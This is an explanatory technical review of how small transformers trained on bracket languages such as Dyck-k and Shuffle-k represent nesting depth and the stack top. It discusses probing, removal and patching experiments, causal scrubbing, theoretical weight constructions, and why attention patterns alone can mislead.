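Whether selectivity would rise too depends on how the control works. If the researchers shuffled the true labels, the control probe could learn only how often each depth occurs, so it would output the most common depth everywhere. A narrower spread of depths would then raise its score along with the real probe's. But the selectivity for Shuffle-6 looks too high for the control to have used shuffled labels. Even in the most deeply nested string of 50 symbols, with 25 opening brackets followed by 25 closing ones, a given type has depth 0 at about 22% of positions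 on average, and the share is higher in shallower strings. A control probe trained on shuffled labels would therefore score at least 22%, which would limit selectivity to about 78%.

The reported 85.8% suggests that the control scored below this majority-class baseline, if the strings came from the same kind of generator. That could happen if each random label was equally likely to be any depth. A narrower spread of depths would then raise the real probe's accuracy but not the control's, which could explain the whole trend.

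Testing the probes on a sample in which every depth is equally common would remove this effect. To test Tiwari and colleagues' own explanation, one could add meaningless symbols to Dyck-1 strings, so that the depth changes at only one symbol in six but takes the same range of values. If selectivity rose, how often the depth changes would be a good explanation.

### Removing the depth direction

Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that probes give no information about causes. The usual next step comes from *Amnesic Probing* (2020), in which Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a language model's hidden states and measured how its predictions changed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) gives the requirements for a convincing result. The property must be readable before removal. Removing it must lower performance, and by more than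 removing the same amount of random information does. Adding it back must bring performance close to its original level.

Singh applied a removal test to one-layer, four-head networks trained on Shuffle-k. Their hidden states were vectors of 64 numbers, and by the 25th pass through the training data they predicted the legal symbols perfectly on held-out strings of up to 50 symbols. Singh trained a linear probe for each bracket type's depth and put its weights into a matrix with one row per depth. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, then gave the direction **w** along which these rows vary most. With **w** scaled to length 1, the edit to a hidden state **h** is

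**h′** = **h** − α(**w** · **h**)**w**.

At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the edit removes the whole component of **h** along **w**.

Suppose the hidden states have two coordinates and the probe's weights are (−2, 0) for depth 0, (1, 0.5) for depth 1 and (1, −0.5) for depth 2. These weights vary most along the first coordinate, so **w** is (1, 0). Removing it turns the hidden state (0.9, 0.2) into (0, 0.2). The second coordinate still separates depth 1 from depth 2, but a linear classifier can no longer separate zero from positive depth. Removing the main direction of a depth probe can therefore destroy a zero flag but leave finer information about depth.

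As α increased, the share of strings with correct predictions at every position fell to nearly 0. The share of positions with correct predictions also fell, but less. Removing random directions had no effect. Singh reports these results for Shuffle-6 and gives results for Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-8 in an appendix. Singh concludes that the stack representation is "causally necessary for the model's internal computation".

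### What the output layer reads

The edit comes just before the output layer, a linear map followed by a function that turns each score into a probability. Singh passed the edited vectors through this layer only. The result is good evidence that the output layer reads the removed direction, but very little evidence about how the network computed depth, because that computation had finished before the edit.

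In a one-layer transformer, the final hidden state at each position goes only to the output layer. Editing it cannot affect later positions, so re-running the network after the edit would not help. Singh states that the test isolates the effect on the output layer's predictions, and names edits in the middle of the network as future work.

The task also makes the result easy to predict. In Shuffle-k, an opening bracket is always legal, and a closing bracket is legal exactly when its own type has a depth above zero. Singh's networks have no end marker to predict, so k zero flags, each showing whether one bracket type has depth zero, determine every correct answer. The output layer has a list of weights for each symbol, and the list for the closing round bracket is in effect a linear probe for whether any round bracket is open. Any network that solves this task must therefore have a readable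 zero flag in its final hidden state, whether it computes the flag by counting or by some other method.

Losing that flag is enough to make whole-string accuracy fall to near zero. If the output layer gives the same answer about closing round brackets at every position after the edit, "legal" is wrong at the end of every string, where no bracket is open, and "illegal" is wrong in every string that contains a round bracket. Either way, nearly every string counts as a failure, even if the predictions for all the other symbols are right.

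The random directions are a weak comparison. Removing **w** changes a symbol's score by α(**w** · **h**)(**w** · **v**), where **v** is the output layer's weights for that symbol. In 64 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/8 with any given vector, so both factors are small and the change is typically only about 1/64 of the largest possible one. Removing a random direction would probably do little even if the probe's direction had no special connection with depth.

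Random baselines can also be unstable. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports experiments on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. When the researchers kept only a few random directions of its hidden states, accuracy varied so much that a single random baseline could mislead. Hewitt and Liang's control task is not a good substitute because, as Elazar and colleagues point out, removing the directions its classifier uses erases word identity, which a language model needs for almost everything.

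A better comparison for Shuffle-k would use the probe directions for the other bracket types. If the round-bracket direction is specific to round brackets, removing it should damage predictions about closing round brackets but not closing square brackets. Singh reports accuracy only for the whole set of predicted symbols, which can't show whether this happens. The experiment also doesn't put the depth information back and check that performance recovers, which is the last requirement for a removal test.

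In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, however, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found that depth was readable in networks trained on 20 to 40 bracket types, but that removing the depth direction had little effect.

### Telling a counter from a zero flag

Editing the final hidden state cannot show whether Singh's networks contain a full counter, because only the component along the output layer's weights affects the predictions, and those predictions depend only on whether each depth is zero. An experimenter has to intervene earlier or change the task.

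The output of the attention layer, before the feed-forward part, is a natural place to intervene. If the network averages brackets to get the depth-to-length ratio, each opening bracket in a string adds the same amount to this output, and that amount is smaller in longer strings. The experimenter could measure the amount, subtract it one or more times, and run the feed-forward part and the output layer on the result. At depth 3, the network should still treat a closing bracket as legal after one or two subtractions, but not after three. At depth 5, it should take five subtractions to make a closing bracket illegal. If the attention output contained only a flag for whether the depth is zero, the number of subtractions needed would not track the depth.

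Changing the task would also work, but to require a full count, the new task would have to ask for the depth itself or make a different symbol legal at each depth. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses next-symbol prediction with depth limits of 4 and 8. With a limit of 4, the network must distinguish depth 3 from depth 4 as well as depth 0 from depth 1, but a pair of flags would still be enough for this. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that small transformers learn depth limits badly, so the experimenter would first need a network that had mastered the new task.

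### Swapping activations in a bracket classifier

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested a more complete account of how a bracket network works. They wrote down what each important part of the network was supposed to compute, then replaced activations (the numbers inside the network) with activations from other strings that should have been interchangeable if the account was correct. They called this method *Causal Scrubbing*.

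The network had three layers with two attention heads each, and it classified strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It had no causal mask, so every position could attend to the whole string, and it produced its output at a marker placed before the first bracket. It was 99.99% accurate on the random strings used in the study.

Earlier analysis had suggested that the network combines two tests:

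- The count test requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and an opening bracket at the start.
- The "never below zero" test works from the right-hand end. It requires that no final stretch of the string contain more opening than closing brackets.

A string is balanced exactly when it passes both tests. For example, `())(` passes the count test but fails the other, because nothing closes its final opening bracket.

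Both tests rely on a head in the first layer. At an opening bracket, this head spreads most of its attention over that position and everything to its right, so it computes roughly the proportion p of opening brackets in that stretch. The stretch's depth-to-length ratio is then 2p − 1. The vectors the head contributed for opening and closing brackets pointed in almost opposite directions (cosine −0.995), as they do in the hand-built network for Dyck-1. The trained network learned from yes-or-no labels, so averaging can also emerge from whole-string classification.

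The researchers tested the claim that a later head matters only through the result of the count test. They ran the network on one string but replaced that head's output with its output on another string, chosen at random from those with the same count-test result. In parts of the network that the hypothesis treated as irrelevant, they substituted activations from unrelated strings. If the hypothesis is right, these swaps should leave the final answer unchanged. Each swapped activation is one the network produces on some string, whereas removing an activation can create a vector that never occurs in normal use.

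The researchers measured the damage with the network's loss, a penalty that is especially large for confident wrong answers. On their scale, 100% is the intact network's loss (0.0003) and 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels (4.30).

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads check for equal numbers of brackets, one head runs the "never below zero" test | 88% |
| The same, but the first two heads also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 93% |
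| As in the row above, with the count test computed from the first-layer head's output at the first bracket | 88% |
| The "never below zero" test uses a separate result from each position | 77% |
| The same, with p adjusted for the attention that the first-layer head pays to earlier brackets | 84% |
| The detailed accounts of both tests combined | 72% |

The swaps behind the 93% result preserved only whether a string passed or failed each test, not the number of brackets involved. The network still answered fairly well, which suggests that its later heads mainly pass on yes-or-no flags rather than counts, while the graded quantity appears in the first layer.

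But the percentages look better than they should. Only 26% of the test strings were balanced, and a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability that the string was balanced would have a loss of 0.573, or a score of about 87% on the researchers' scale. The combined hypothesis left a loss of 1.22, about twice as high. The researchers acknowledged this but argued that the explanation was still meaningful, because the altered network stayed very confident and so its mistakes added heavily to the loss. Its accuracy partly supports this argument. In a version of the 88% experiment that also specified the direction in which the first-layer head writes p, the network classified 87% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

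A higher score did not always mean a better explanation either. When the researchers split the input to the "never below zero" head into several parts and took each part from a different string, the score rose from 77% to 84%. They concluded that the rise was not genuine, because mixing the parts had obscured signals their hypothesis failed to explain. In a later comment on *Causal Scrubbing*, one of the researchers regretted thinking they knew how to interpret the numbers.

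Comparing similar hypotheses is more informative than the percentages. Adding the requirement that the string start with an opening bracket cut the loss from about 0.53 to 0.30, which is good evidence that the network checks the first bracket. The 88% score did not show that the simpler hypothesis lacked this check, because strings that pass the simpler test usually pass the more exact one too.

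## How attention finds the matching open bracket

When a language has several types of bracket, depth alone does not determine which closing bracket is legal, so a transformer must also identify the top of the stack, which is the most recent open bracket not yet closed. It can do this without a stack because the bracket is still in the string and attention can copy information from any earlier position. The transformer only has to locate the right position.

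It can use depth to do this, in two steps:

1. Compute the depth at every position. An opening bracket counts towards its own depth.
2. At the current position, attend to the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth, and copy its type.

On `([{}])`, with a start token at depth 0, the steps give:

| Position | Bracket | Depth | Latest opening bracket at this depth | What can close next |
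|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | `(` at 1 | `)` |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | `[` at 2 | `]` |
| 3 | `{` | 3 | `{` at 3 | `}` |
| 4 | `}` | 2 | `[` at 2 | `]` |
| 5 | `]` | 1 | `(` at 1 | `)` |
| 6 | `)` | 0 | none, so the start token | nothing, and the string may end |

The rule needs the latest opening bracket at the current depth because in strings like `[](`, both opening brackets have depth 1 but only the second is still open. The rule works after any prefix of a correctly nested string. The bracket at the top of the stack is at the current depth because the brackets open now are the same ones that were open just after it appeared. Any later opening bracket is nested inside it and is therefore deeper.

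To check a complete string, the network compares each closing bracket with the latest opening bracket at the depth just before it. In `([)]`, the depth just before `)` is 2, and the latest opening bracket at that depth is `[`. The types differ, so the string is invalid, although a pair of counters would have accepted it.

### From a ratio to an address

Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) turned this algorithm into transformer weights for Dyck-(k,D) in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*. They had to solve two problems. First, uniform attention gives the ratio of depth to length, which differs between positions at the same depth. Second, an attention score is the product of a query and a key, so if both were plain depths, the deepest bracket would score highest instead of the one at the matching depth.

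The solution represents each depth as a direction. At position i with depth d, the first feed-forward part forms the pair d/i and (D+2−d)/i. Layer normalisation rescales this pair to a fixed length, which cancels the shared factor 1/i, so each depth corresponds to one point on a quarter circle wherever it occurs in the string. If these points are scaled to length 1, the dot product of two of them is 1 when the depths are equal and less than 1 − 1/(10D²) when they differ.

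In the second layer, the attention score that position i gives to position j is the sum of three terms:

- 20D² times the product of the two depth vectors
- 2 if j holds an opening bracket or the start token, and 0 otherwise
- j/n, where n is the maximum length

The first term rules out wrong depths, the second rules out closing brackets, and the third favours later positions. Here are the scores at position 4 of `([{}])`, with D = 3 and n = 6:

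| Position j | Bracket | Depth term | Opening term | Position term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 169.5 | 2 | 0.17 | 171.7 |
| 2 | `[` | 180 | 2 | 0.33 | **182.3** |
| 3 | `{` | 166.2 | 2 | 0.50 | 168.7 |
| 4 | `}` | 180 | 0 | 0.67 | 180.7 |

The matching bracket, `[`, gets the highest score. The margin can be much smaller than it is here, because only the position term separates two opening brackets at the same depth, and that term may differ by as little as 2/n. The construction assumes that all the attention weight goes to the highest-scoring position, which softmax approximates only if the scores are multiplied by a factor that grows with n.

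The last feed-forward layer determines which symbols can legally come next. The copied type gives the legal closing bracket, a copied start token means that the string may end, and the depth vector shows whether another bracket can open without exceeding the depth limit D.

### Layers, memory and precision

Identifying one of k bracket types takes about log₂ k bits, or 5 bits for 20 types, so the vectors in these constructions need to grow only logarithmically with k.

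| Construction | Language | Task | Layers | Vector size | Position information supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth matching (Yao and colleagues) | Dyck-(k,D) | next symbol | 2 | order log k | i/n |
| Depth matching (Yao and colleagues) | Dyck-(k,D) | whole string | 3 | order log k | i/n |
| Bracket cancelling (Yao and colleagues) | Dyck-(k,D) | whole string | D + 1 | order log k | i/n |
| Depth matching (Yao and colleagues) | Dyck-k | next symbol | 2 | order log k | i/n, i/n³ and n |
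| Depth matching (Hayakawa and Sato) | Dyck-k | next symbol | 3 | order log k | none |
| Depth matching (Hayakawa and Sato) | Dyck-k | whole string | 5 | order log k | none |

Bracket cancelling matches brackets without computing depth. In each layer, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on each side, and the layer marks neighbours that form a pair as matched. On `([{}])`, the first layer matches `{}`, the second `[]` and the third `()`, and a fourth layer checks that no unmatched brackets remain. Yang and colleagues give a step-by-step version for Dyck-(1,2). The method needs one layer for each level of nesting. It also needs attention in both directions, so it does not suit a network with an ordinary causal mask.

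Depth matching needs only two layers for any depth limit D, but on a string of length n each number needs on the order of log n bits, since otherwise some positions would share the same code. Yao and colleagues proved that a network whose heads each attend to a single position cannot recognise even Dyck-(k,2) if its precision grows more slowly than log n. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs can work at fixed precision, but their memory must grow in proportion to D log k, because they have to carry the whole stack forward.

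To remove the depth limit, Yao and colleagues replace D with n in the depth vectors. The network then needs n as an input, and the vectors for neighbouring depths move much closer together as strings get longer. Yao and colleagues doubt that training would find this version. Hahn proved in 2020 that softmax networks cannot model Dyck-k perfectly if their outputs change only at a limited rate as their inputs change. The proof does not apply to this construction because layer normalisation can magnify a small difference by a factor of order n.

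Hayakawa and Sato (2025) proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* that the network doesn't need positional encodings if it has a causal mask and a start token. If a head averages evenly over all the tokens so far, and the start token has the value 1 while all others have the value 0, its output is 1/2 at the first bracket, 1/3 at the second and 1/4 at the third, which identifies the position. In their network for next-symbol prediction, the first layer computes positions, the second computes depths, and the third uses matching depths to retrieve the legal closing bracket.

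Recognizing a whole string takes two more layers. A closing bracket's depth is one less than its partner's, so the network computes both the depth and the depth plus one before it matches brackets. A final layer then collects any mismatches and checks that the depth ends at zero. Hayakawa and Sato compare their result with a two-layer construction from 2023 by Wen and colleagues, which also needs no positional encodings but has vectors that grow as k²D². Hayakawa and Sato's proof assumes infinitely precise numbers, some of them large, so it is unclear whether their construction would work in the 16-bit arithmetic that many real models use.

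### Stack-like attention in trained networks

*How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) reported the second step in trained networks before anyone had published these weights. The study is an experiment, so it doesn't prove how many layers or how much memory the task requires. Its networks had two layers and four heads and were trained on next-symbol prediction, using strings of 2 to 50 symbols. In networks with a start symbol, a second-layer head put almost all its attention weight on a single position, either the last unmatched opening bracket or the start symbol.

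On Dyck-2 strings of 76 to 100 symbols, networks with the start symbol predicted every position correctly in 93.3% of strings, compared with 14.5% for networks without it and 88.3% for an LSTM. On strings of 102 to 126 symbols, the network with the start symbol fell to 58.8% and the LSTM to 73.2%.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared the attention weights with a real stack. They called a string compatible if, at every closing bracket that left something on the stack, at least one head gave its highest weight to the bracket now on top of the stack. For networks with the start symbol, all strings of the training lengths were compatible. On longer strings, compatibility and accuracy fell together, with a correlation of about 0.9 or more. The Dyck-2 network without a start symbol had almost no compatible strings, even at training lengths where its accuracy was close to perfect, so training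 can also produce solutions that don't use stack-like attention.

Hayakawa and Sato, by contrast, saw no noticeable benefit from a start token in networks they trained on Dyck-8. The studies may disagree because they measured different things. Ebrahimi and colleagues required a network to predict the full set of legal symbols, so it had to detect when the stack was empty. Hayakawa and Sato measured how much of the probability assigned to closing brackets went to the correct one, which does not penalise a network for predicting a closing bracket when nothing is open.

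How position is encoded also affects whether the method works on longer strings. Yao and colleagues trained networks on Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 1,400. A single number proportional to position, kept separate from the bracket's vector, gave near-perfect accuracy on closing brackets. The usual encodings, which the network adds to that vector, worked at the training lengths but not beyond them. Hayakawa and Sato similarly found that positional encodings raised accuracy on Dyck-8 at the training lengths but lowered it on longer strings.

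### Cutting the link to the stack top

A head that attends to the stack top might still have no effect on the output. Sharma and colleagues tested this by intervening on the attention weights. Their main networks, trained as language models on 10,000 strings from Dyck-(20,10), had two layers with one head each and vectors of 16, 32 or 64 numbers. They also trained networks with 64-number vectors on four harder languages, using 200,000 strings for each.

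The main measure was long-distance accuracy, the share of correct predictions for closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching open brackets. The main networks scored between 98.2% and 100%. The first layer spread its attention widely, as averaging would require. In the second layer, the networks with 64-number vectors placed 0.98 to 0.997 of their attention weight on the true stack top, compared with about 0.013 under uniform attention.

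The researchers then blocked the link from the predicting position to the stack top by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. In the harder languages, this lowered long-distance accuracy by 0.967 on average. Blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. The random links are an easy comparison, since all the other positions together hold only about 2% of the weight. A comparison with blind guessing tells us more:

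| Language | Weight on stack top | Accuracy before | Accuracy after blocking | Guessing among k types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20,18) | 0.986 | 0.9999 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 0.983 | 0.998 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Dyck-(40,10) | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.027 | 0.025 |

The accuracies after blocking come from subtracting the reported drops. They are so close to 1/k that the networks seem to have had no other source of information about the bracket's type.

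Activation patching shows where information about the opening bracket's type arrives. The researchers changed the type of one opening bracket and kept the cases where the network then predicted the wrong closing bracket. They ran the network on the altered string but restored the original hidden state at one position and one stage of the computation. Restoring the state at the predicting position had essentially no effect before the second layer's attention but fully repaired the prediction after it.

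Sharma and colleagues point out that the full repair was inevitable. No attention follows the second layer's, so once the predicting position has its original state, the rest of the computation must give the original output. The lack of any repair at earlier stages is the informative result. It means the bracket's type had not yet reached the predicting position in a form the network could use. But the test does not show how the head finds the right bracket, because changing a bracket's type does not change any depth.

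### What the depth signal does

If these networks use the two-step algorithm, the second layer needs depth to direct its attention. Sharma and colleagues first used linear probes to look for depth. In the main network with 64-number vectors, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth and explained 44% of its variation. In the harder languages, the probes' predictions explained 71% to 89% of the variation.

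A second probe predicted the distance between two tokens in the tree formed by the nested brackets. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances, and its squared errors were larger than those from always guessing the average. The distance result seems too weak to support the paper's description of both quantities as strongly decodable. By comparison, a probe for the type of bracket at the top of the stack was 100% accurate.

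In the harder languages, removing the depth directions from the hidden states did not lower long-distance accuracy. Removing the distance probe's two main directions also had no effect, while removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average. Removing eight directions lowered it by 1.5 points when they came from the distance probe and by 48.5 points when they were random. This is probably because a vector of 64 numbers has to distinguish 20 types of bracket, so random directions often carry information about type, while the distance directions happen not to.

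Sharma and colleagues conclude that the predictions do not depend on these directions in the hidden states. This is compatible with the two-step algorithm because they fitted the probes to hidden states from the final block, where the second attention layer has already retrieved the bracket's type. At that stage, depth is no longer needed to choose the closing bracket. Their description suggests that they removed the directions from these same states, in which case accuracy should hardly change even if the model uses the two-step algorithm.

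In an appendix experiment, the researchers intervened earlier, translating the probe directions into the second layer's query and key spaces, removing them there, and recomputing the attention weights. The weight on the stack top fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions, by 0.82 with 16 and by 0.89 with 32. Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys was also very damaging, as one would expect if the head works by comparing the two. Keeping only these directions was harmful too, so the head must also use other information. In Yao and colleagues' construction, that would include the position and whether a bracket is an opening one.

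This suggests that the depth signal helps to steer attention, but the evidence is weaker than for the link to the stack top. Sharma and colleagues report no comparison with random removals for this test, and random removals were very damaging elsewhere in their experiments. The test also removed thirty-two dimensions, which is half of the vector. Sharma and colleagues describe these directions only as "probe-aligned", without separating depth from distance.

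Changing the depth signal would be a more specific test than removing it. After `([{}` the depth is 2, and attention should go to `[`. If an experimenter edited the query to encode depth 1, attention should move to `(` and the network should predict `)`. There would be no reason to expect that particular mistake from a network that found the bracket in some other way.

Sharma and colleagues repeated the training from several random starting points, and one of the resulting networks reached similar accuracy but had the specialised attention in its first layer. This is hard to reconcile with the two-step algorithm because, as with Reset-Dyck-1, a first-layer attention score cannot depend on the symbols between the two positions it compares. The researchers leave open how this network works.

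The researchers found something similar when they trained the same kind of network to make a verb agree with its subject in template sentences, with up to three distracting nouns between the two. In three of the four networks, blocking the second layer's link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also used its first layer, and failed only when the researchers blocked the link in both layers.

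### Why removing depth is fatal in other networks

In Singh's Shuffle-k networks, described earlier, removing a depth direction just before the output ruined the predictions. The output layer for Shuffle-k must read k zero flags, one for each bracket type, whereas for Dyck-k it needs only the type of the bracket on top of the stack. Dyck-k also requires no separate test for depth zero, because attention to the start token already signals an empty stack.

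Hayakawa and Sato's results on vector size show the same difference. They proved that a network that generates Shuffle-k needs vectors whose size grows at least about as fast as k/log k, while vectors of order log k are enough for Dyck-k. Shuffle-6 has 64 possible sets of legal closing brackets, but Dyck-6 has only seven, because at most one type can legally close at a time. The final hidden state in a Shuffle-k network has to hold the depth information itself, whereas in a Dyck-k network it needs to hold only the result of a lookup that used depth.

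The measures of success also differ. Singh scored whether the model predicted the complete set of legal symbols, and Sharma and colleagues scored whether it predicted the correct type for distant closing brackets. Their languages also have a depth limit, and the output layer needs some information about depth to predict that no further bracket may open there. Removing depth information could have damaged those predictions without affecting long-distance accuracy.

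Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied bracket matching in Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model with ordinary pretraining on text and code. They report a five-stage circuit for the task, identified and checked with interventions. With four bracket types, the model predicts only 59.5% of closing brackets correctly, but most of its errors are opening brackets, and it ranks the right closing bracket above the other three 86% of the time.

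## Why attention patterns alone do not reveal the algorithm

In Sharma and colleagues' networks, nearly all of the second layer's attention falls on the stack top, so a plot of the attention weights appears to show the algorithm. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, warned against reading plots this way. They call a method myopic if it examines one part of a network, such as an attention pattern or a weight matrix, in isolation. They proved that a transformer can predict Dyck-(k,D) perfectly with many different attention patterns, including a uniform one. They also found that their trained networks mostly did not attend to the stack top.

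### Why a matched pair must cancel

The main theorem concerns language models with two layers, a causal mask and a start token. Wen and colleagues assume a **minimal first layer**, whose output for each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth. The second layer therefore receives no information about position. This restriction doesn't weaken their conclusion, because a less restricted first layer can only add solutions.

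If a prefix ends in a closing bracket and at least one bracket is still open, inserting a matched pair such as `[]` earlier in the string changes neither the current depth nor the stack top, so it should not change the prediction. The balance condition follows from this requirement.

Each bracket x adds e^s(x,c) **v**(x) to the attention output at c, where s(x,c) is the attention score and **v**(x) is the value vector with its mean subtracted. Softmax then divides the sum by a positive number. In these networks, layer normalisation immediately rescales the result to length 1, so only its direction matters.

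Now insert β copies of a pair made up of an opening bracket o and its partner o′. The sum becomes **t** + β**p**, where **t** comes from the rest of the string and

**p** = e^s(o,c) **v**(o) + e^s(o′,c) **v**(o′).

If **p** is not zero, it dominates as β grows, and the direction of the sum approaches that of **p** whatever the stack top is. The feed-forward part is continuous, so its predictions for two prefixes with different stack tops become almost identical, and at least one must be wrong. A network that is right at every length must therefore have **p** = 0. The two value vectors must point in opposite directions, and their lengths must satisfy

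s(o,c) − s(o′,c) = ln(‖**v**(o′)‖ / ‖**v**(o)‖).

The right-hand side does not involve c, so the gap between the partners' scores must be the same whichever closing bracket is doing the attending. This is the **balance condition**. If **e**(x) is the first layer's output for bracket x, and W_K and W_Q are the matrices that produce keys and queries, the condition is

(**e**(o) − **e**(o′))ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (**e**(c₁) − **e**(c₂)) = 0

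for every matched pair and any two closing brackets c₁ and c₂.

This constrains attention only weakly. For each closing bracket, the weight on each kind of opening bracket can vary freely, as long as the weight on that bracket's partner stays in a fixed proportion to it.

Wen and colleagues also prove a converse. If the first layer's output vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, any balanced attention scores can be part of a perfect predictor. Their construction gives each combination of bracket type and depth its own direction in the value vectors, and makes the vectors of matched brackets cancel. The attention output is then a sum with one vector for each unclosed bracket, so it contains the whole stack. After `([{}`, for example, it combines "round at depth 1" with "square at depth 2". The current depth is 2, so the feed-forward part picks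 out the square bracket.

This moves much of the computation from attention to the feed-forward network. In the construction, that network has six layers instead of the usual two, and its width is of order k²D².

### Three patterns with the same result

Suppose a network has just read `([]`, so the next closing bracket must be round. Its value vectors have three coordinates. The first represents a round bracket opened at depth 1, the second a square bracket opened at depth 2, and the third a square bracket opened at depth 1. The start token's value vector is zero. The table shows three sets of attention weights at the last position, ignoring the mean subtraction.

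| Pattern | Start | `(` | `[` | `]` | Value of `]` | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (0, −1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) |
| Mostly on the finished pair | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0, −3, 0) | (0.10, 0, 0) |
| Mostly on the stack top | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | (0, −1, 0) | (0.97, 0, 0) |

After rescaling, all three outputs are (1, 0, 0), so the rest of the network makes the same prediction. In the second pattern, 80% of the attention weight falls on a pair that cancels and so does not affect the answer. A reader cannot detect this cancellation from the attention weights alone, because it also depends on the value vectors.

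A network is unbalanced if, for example, its attention is still uniform but the value of `]` is shortened to (0, −0.5, 0), so that each finished pair leaves a remainder of 0.5 in the second coordinate. After an unclosed `(` and β copies of `[]`, the output then points along (1, 0.5β, 0). If the unclosed bracket is `[` instead, it points along (0, 0.5β, 1). The cosine between these directions rises from 0.2 with one pair to 0.96 with ten and 0.9996 with a hundred. A network can still distinguish the two cases on short strings, so imperfect balance may go unnoticed in training.

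### Finite strings and approximate balance

Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version for strings of length N. In a nearly optimal network, the norm of the remainder **p** from any one pair is at most C/N times the norm of the attention output on a certain short string. The constant C depends on the depth limit, the error and how quickly the feed-forward part can change its output. A string of length N holds about N/2 pairs, so their remainders can add up to a vector comparable in size to the useful signal, but not arbitrarily larger.

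The theorem requires the loss to be below a small constant times (q(1−q)/k²)^N, where q is the probability that the next bracket is an opening one when both kinds are possible. The bound is this small because the proof needs the network to be right about one specially constructed string, which could be that rare. Wen and colleagues' experiments used q = 0.5 and two bracket types (k = 2) nested at most four deep. For that depth limit, the theorem applies only above 32 symbols, and at N = 33 the factor is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. No ordinary training run could reach such a loss, so only experiments can show whether trained networks are balanced.

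### Why one weight matrix is not enough

A separate theorem about weight matrices covers any transformer with L layers and a somewhat wider transformer with 4L layers and random weights. With high probability, setting some of the random weights to zero can make the larger network closely approximate the original on inputs of limited size. Two of the larger network's layers imitate each original layer, and the remaining 2L layers pass their input on almost unchanged.

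These nearly idle layers can sit anywhere in the large network. Given one of its weight matrices and two different target transformers, such as one that predicts Dyck-2 and one that predicts Shuffle-2, the large network can with high probability be pruned to imitate either target, with the chosen matrix identical in both pruned networks. Someone who inspected only that matrix could not tell which language the pruned network handles.

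This result shows only that two such networks can exist. They can share the matrix because it belongs to a layer that does almost nothing in either of them, and a person chose which weights to remove. The matrices of an ordinarily trained network may still contain useful information about its task.

### What training produces

Wen and colleagues tested whether training favours stack-like attention over the alternatives. They trained two-layer, one-head networks with vectors of 50 numbers on Dyck-(2,4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols. Every network predicted the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time on strings like those in training, but the second layer's attention varied with the random starting point and was mostly not stack-like. The researchers also trained networks with every attention score fixed at zero, which forces uniform attention. These exceeded 99% accuracy, so the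 network does not need selective attention for this small language.

The researchers measured how much two attention patterns differ by summing the squared differences between their weights. They averaged this **attention variation** over pairs of networks. On the string `[[[[]]]](((())))`, 40 networks with different starting points had an average variation of 2.20 with a positional encoding and 2.27 without one, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns.

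Another set of experiments used 40 random strings of 19 symbols, with a random baseline of 3.33. The networks in this set had an extra connection around the normalisation step.

| Language | Number of layers | Variation in layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(2,4) | 2 | 0.05 | 7.7 | – |
| Dyck-(2,4) | 3 | 0.07 | 5.1 | 24.1 |
| Dyck-(2,8) | 2 | 0.09 | 7.6 | – |
| Dyck-(3,4) | 2 | 0.18 | 9.3 | – |
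| Dyck-(3,8) | 2 | 0.18 | 7.0 | – |
| Dyck-(3,8) | 3 | 0.15 | 6.3 | 25.5 |

Scores can exceed the baseline, which is low because random patterns spread their weight thinly. Each position can contribute at most 2 to the total, when two networks put all their weight in different places, so a string of 19 symbols can score about 38. The third layers' scores of about 25 show that those networks concentrated their attention in different places. The low scores in the first layer fit the nearly uniform attention that Wen and colleagues saw there. A score close to the baseline, like 2.20, is harder to interpret because it could come from small differences everywhere or a large difference at a single position.

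When the researchers matched the theorem's setting by fixing a minimal first layer and training the rest, variation was much lower, at 0.24 on the same 16-symbol string. The theorem allows many attention patterns, but models trained from different starting points with the same first layer and training settings learned similar ones. The patterns changed with the learning rate and with the vectors chosen to represent type and depth. One choice was the quarter-circle code from Yao and colleagues' construction, which did not reliably produce the stack-like attention they designed it for.

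The minimal first layer also makes fully stack-like attention impossible. In `()([]`, the two round opening brackets have the same type and depth, so they have identical keys and must get equal weight. Only the second, the top of the stack, is still open, and it can get at most half of the attention. Yao and colleagues' network breaks such ties with a term for position. The experiments with an ordinary trained first layer are therefore more informative, but their attention patterns were also mostly not stack-like.

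Attention can also look meaningful on a task that doesn't require it. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer network to copy bracket strings, outputting the input token at each position. It reached over 90% accuracy, and its attention seemed to pick out closing brackets. But copying requires no information from other positions, so the network can do it using only the connection that carries each token's own vector past the attention part.

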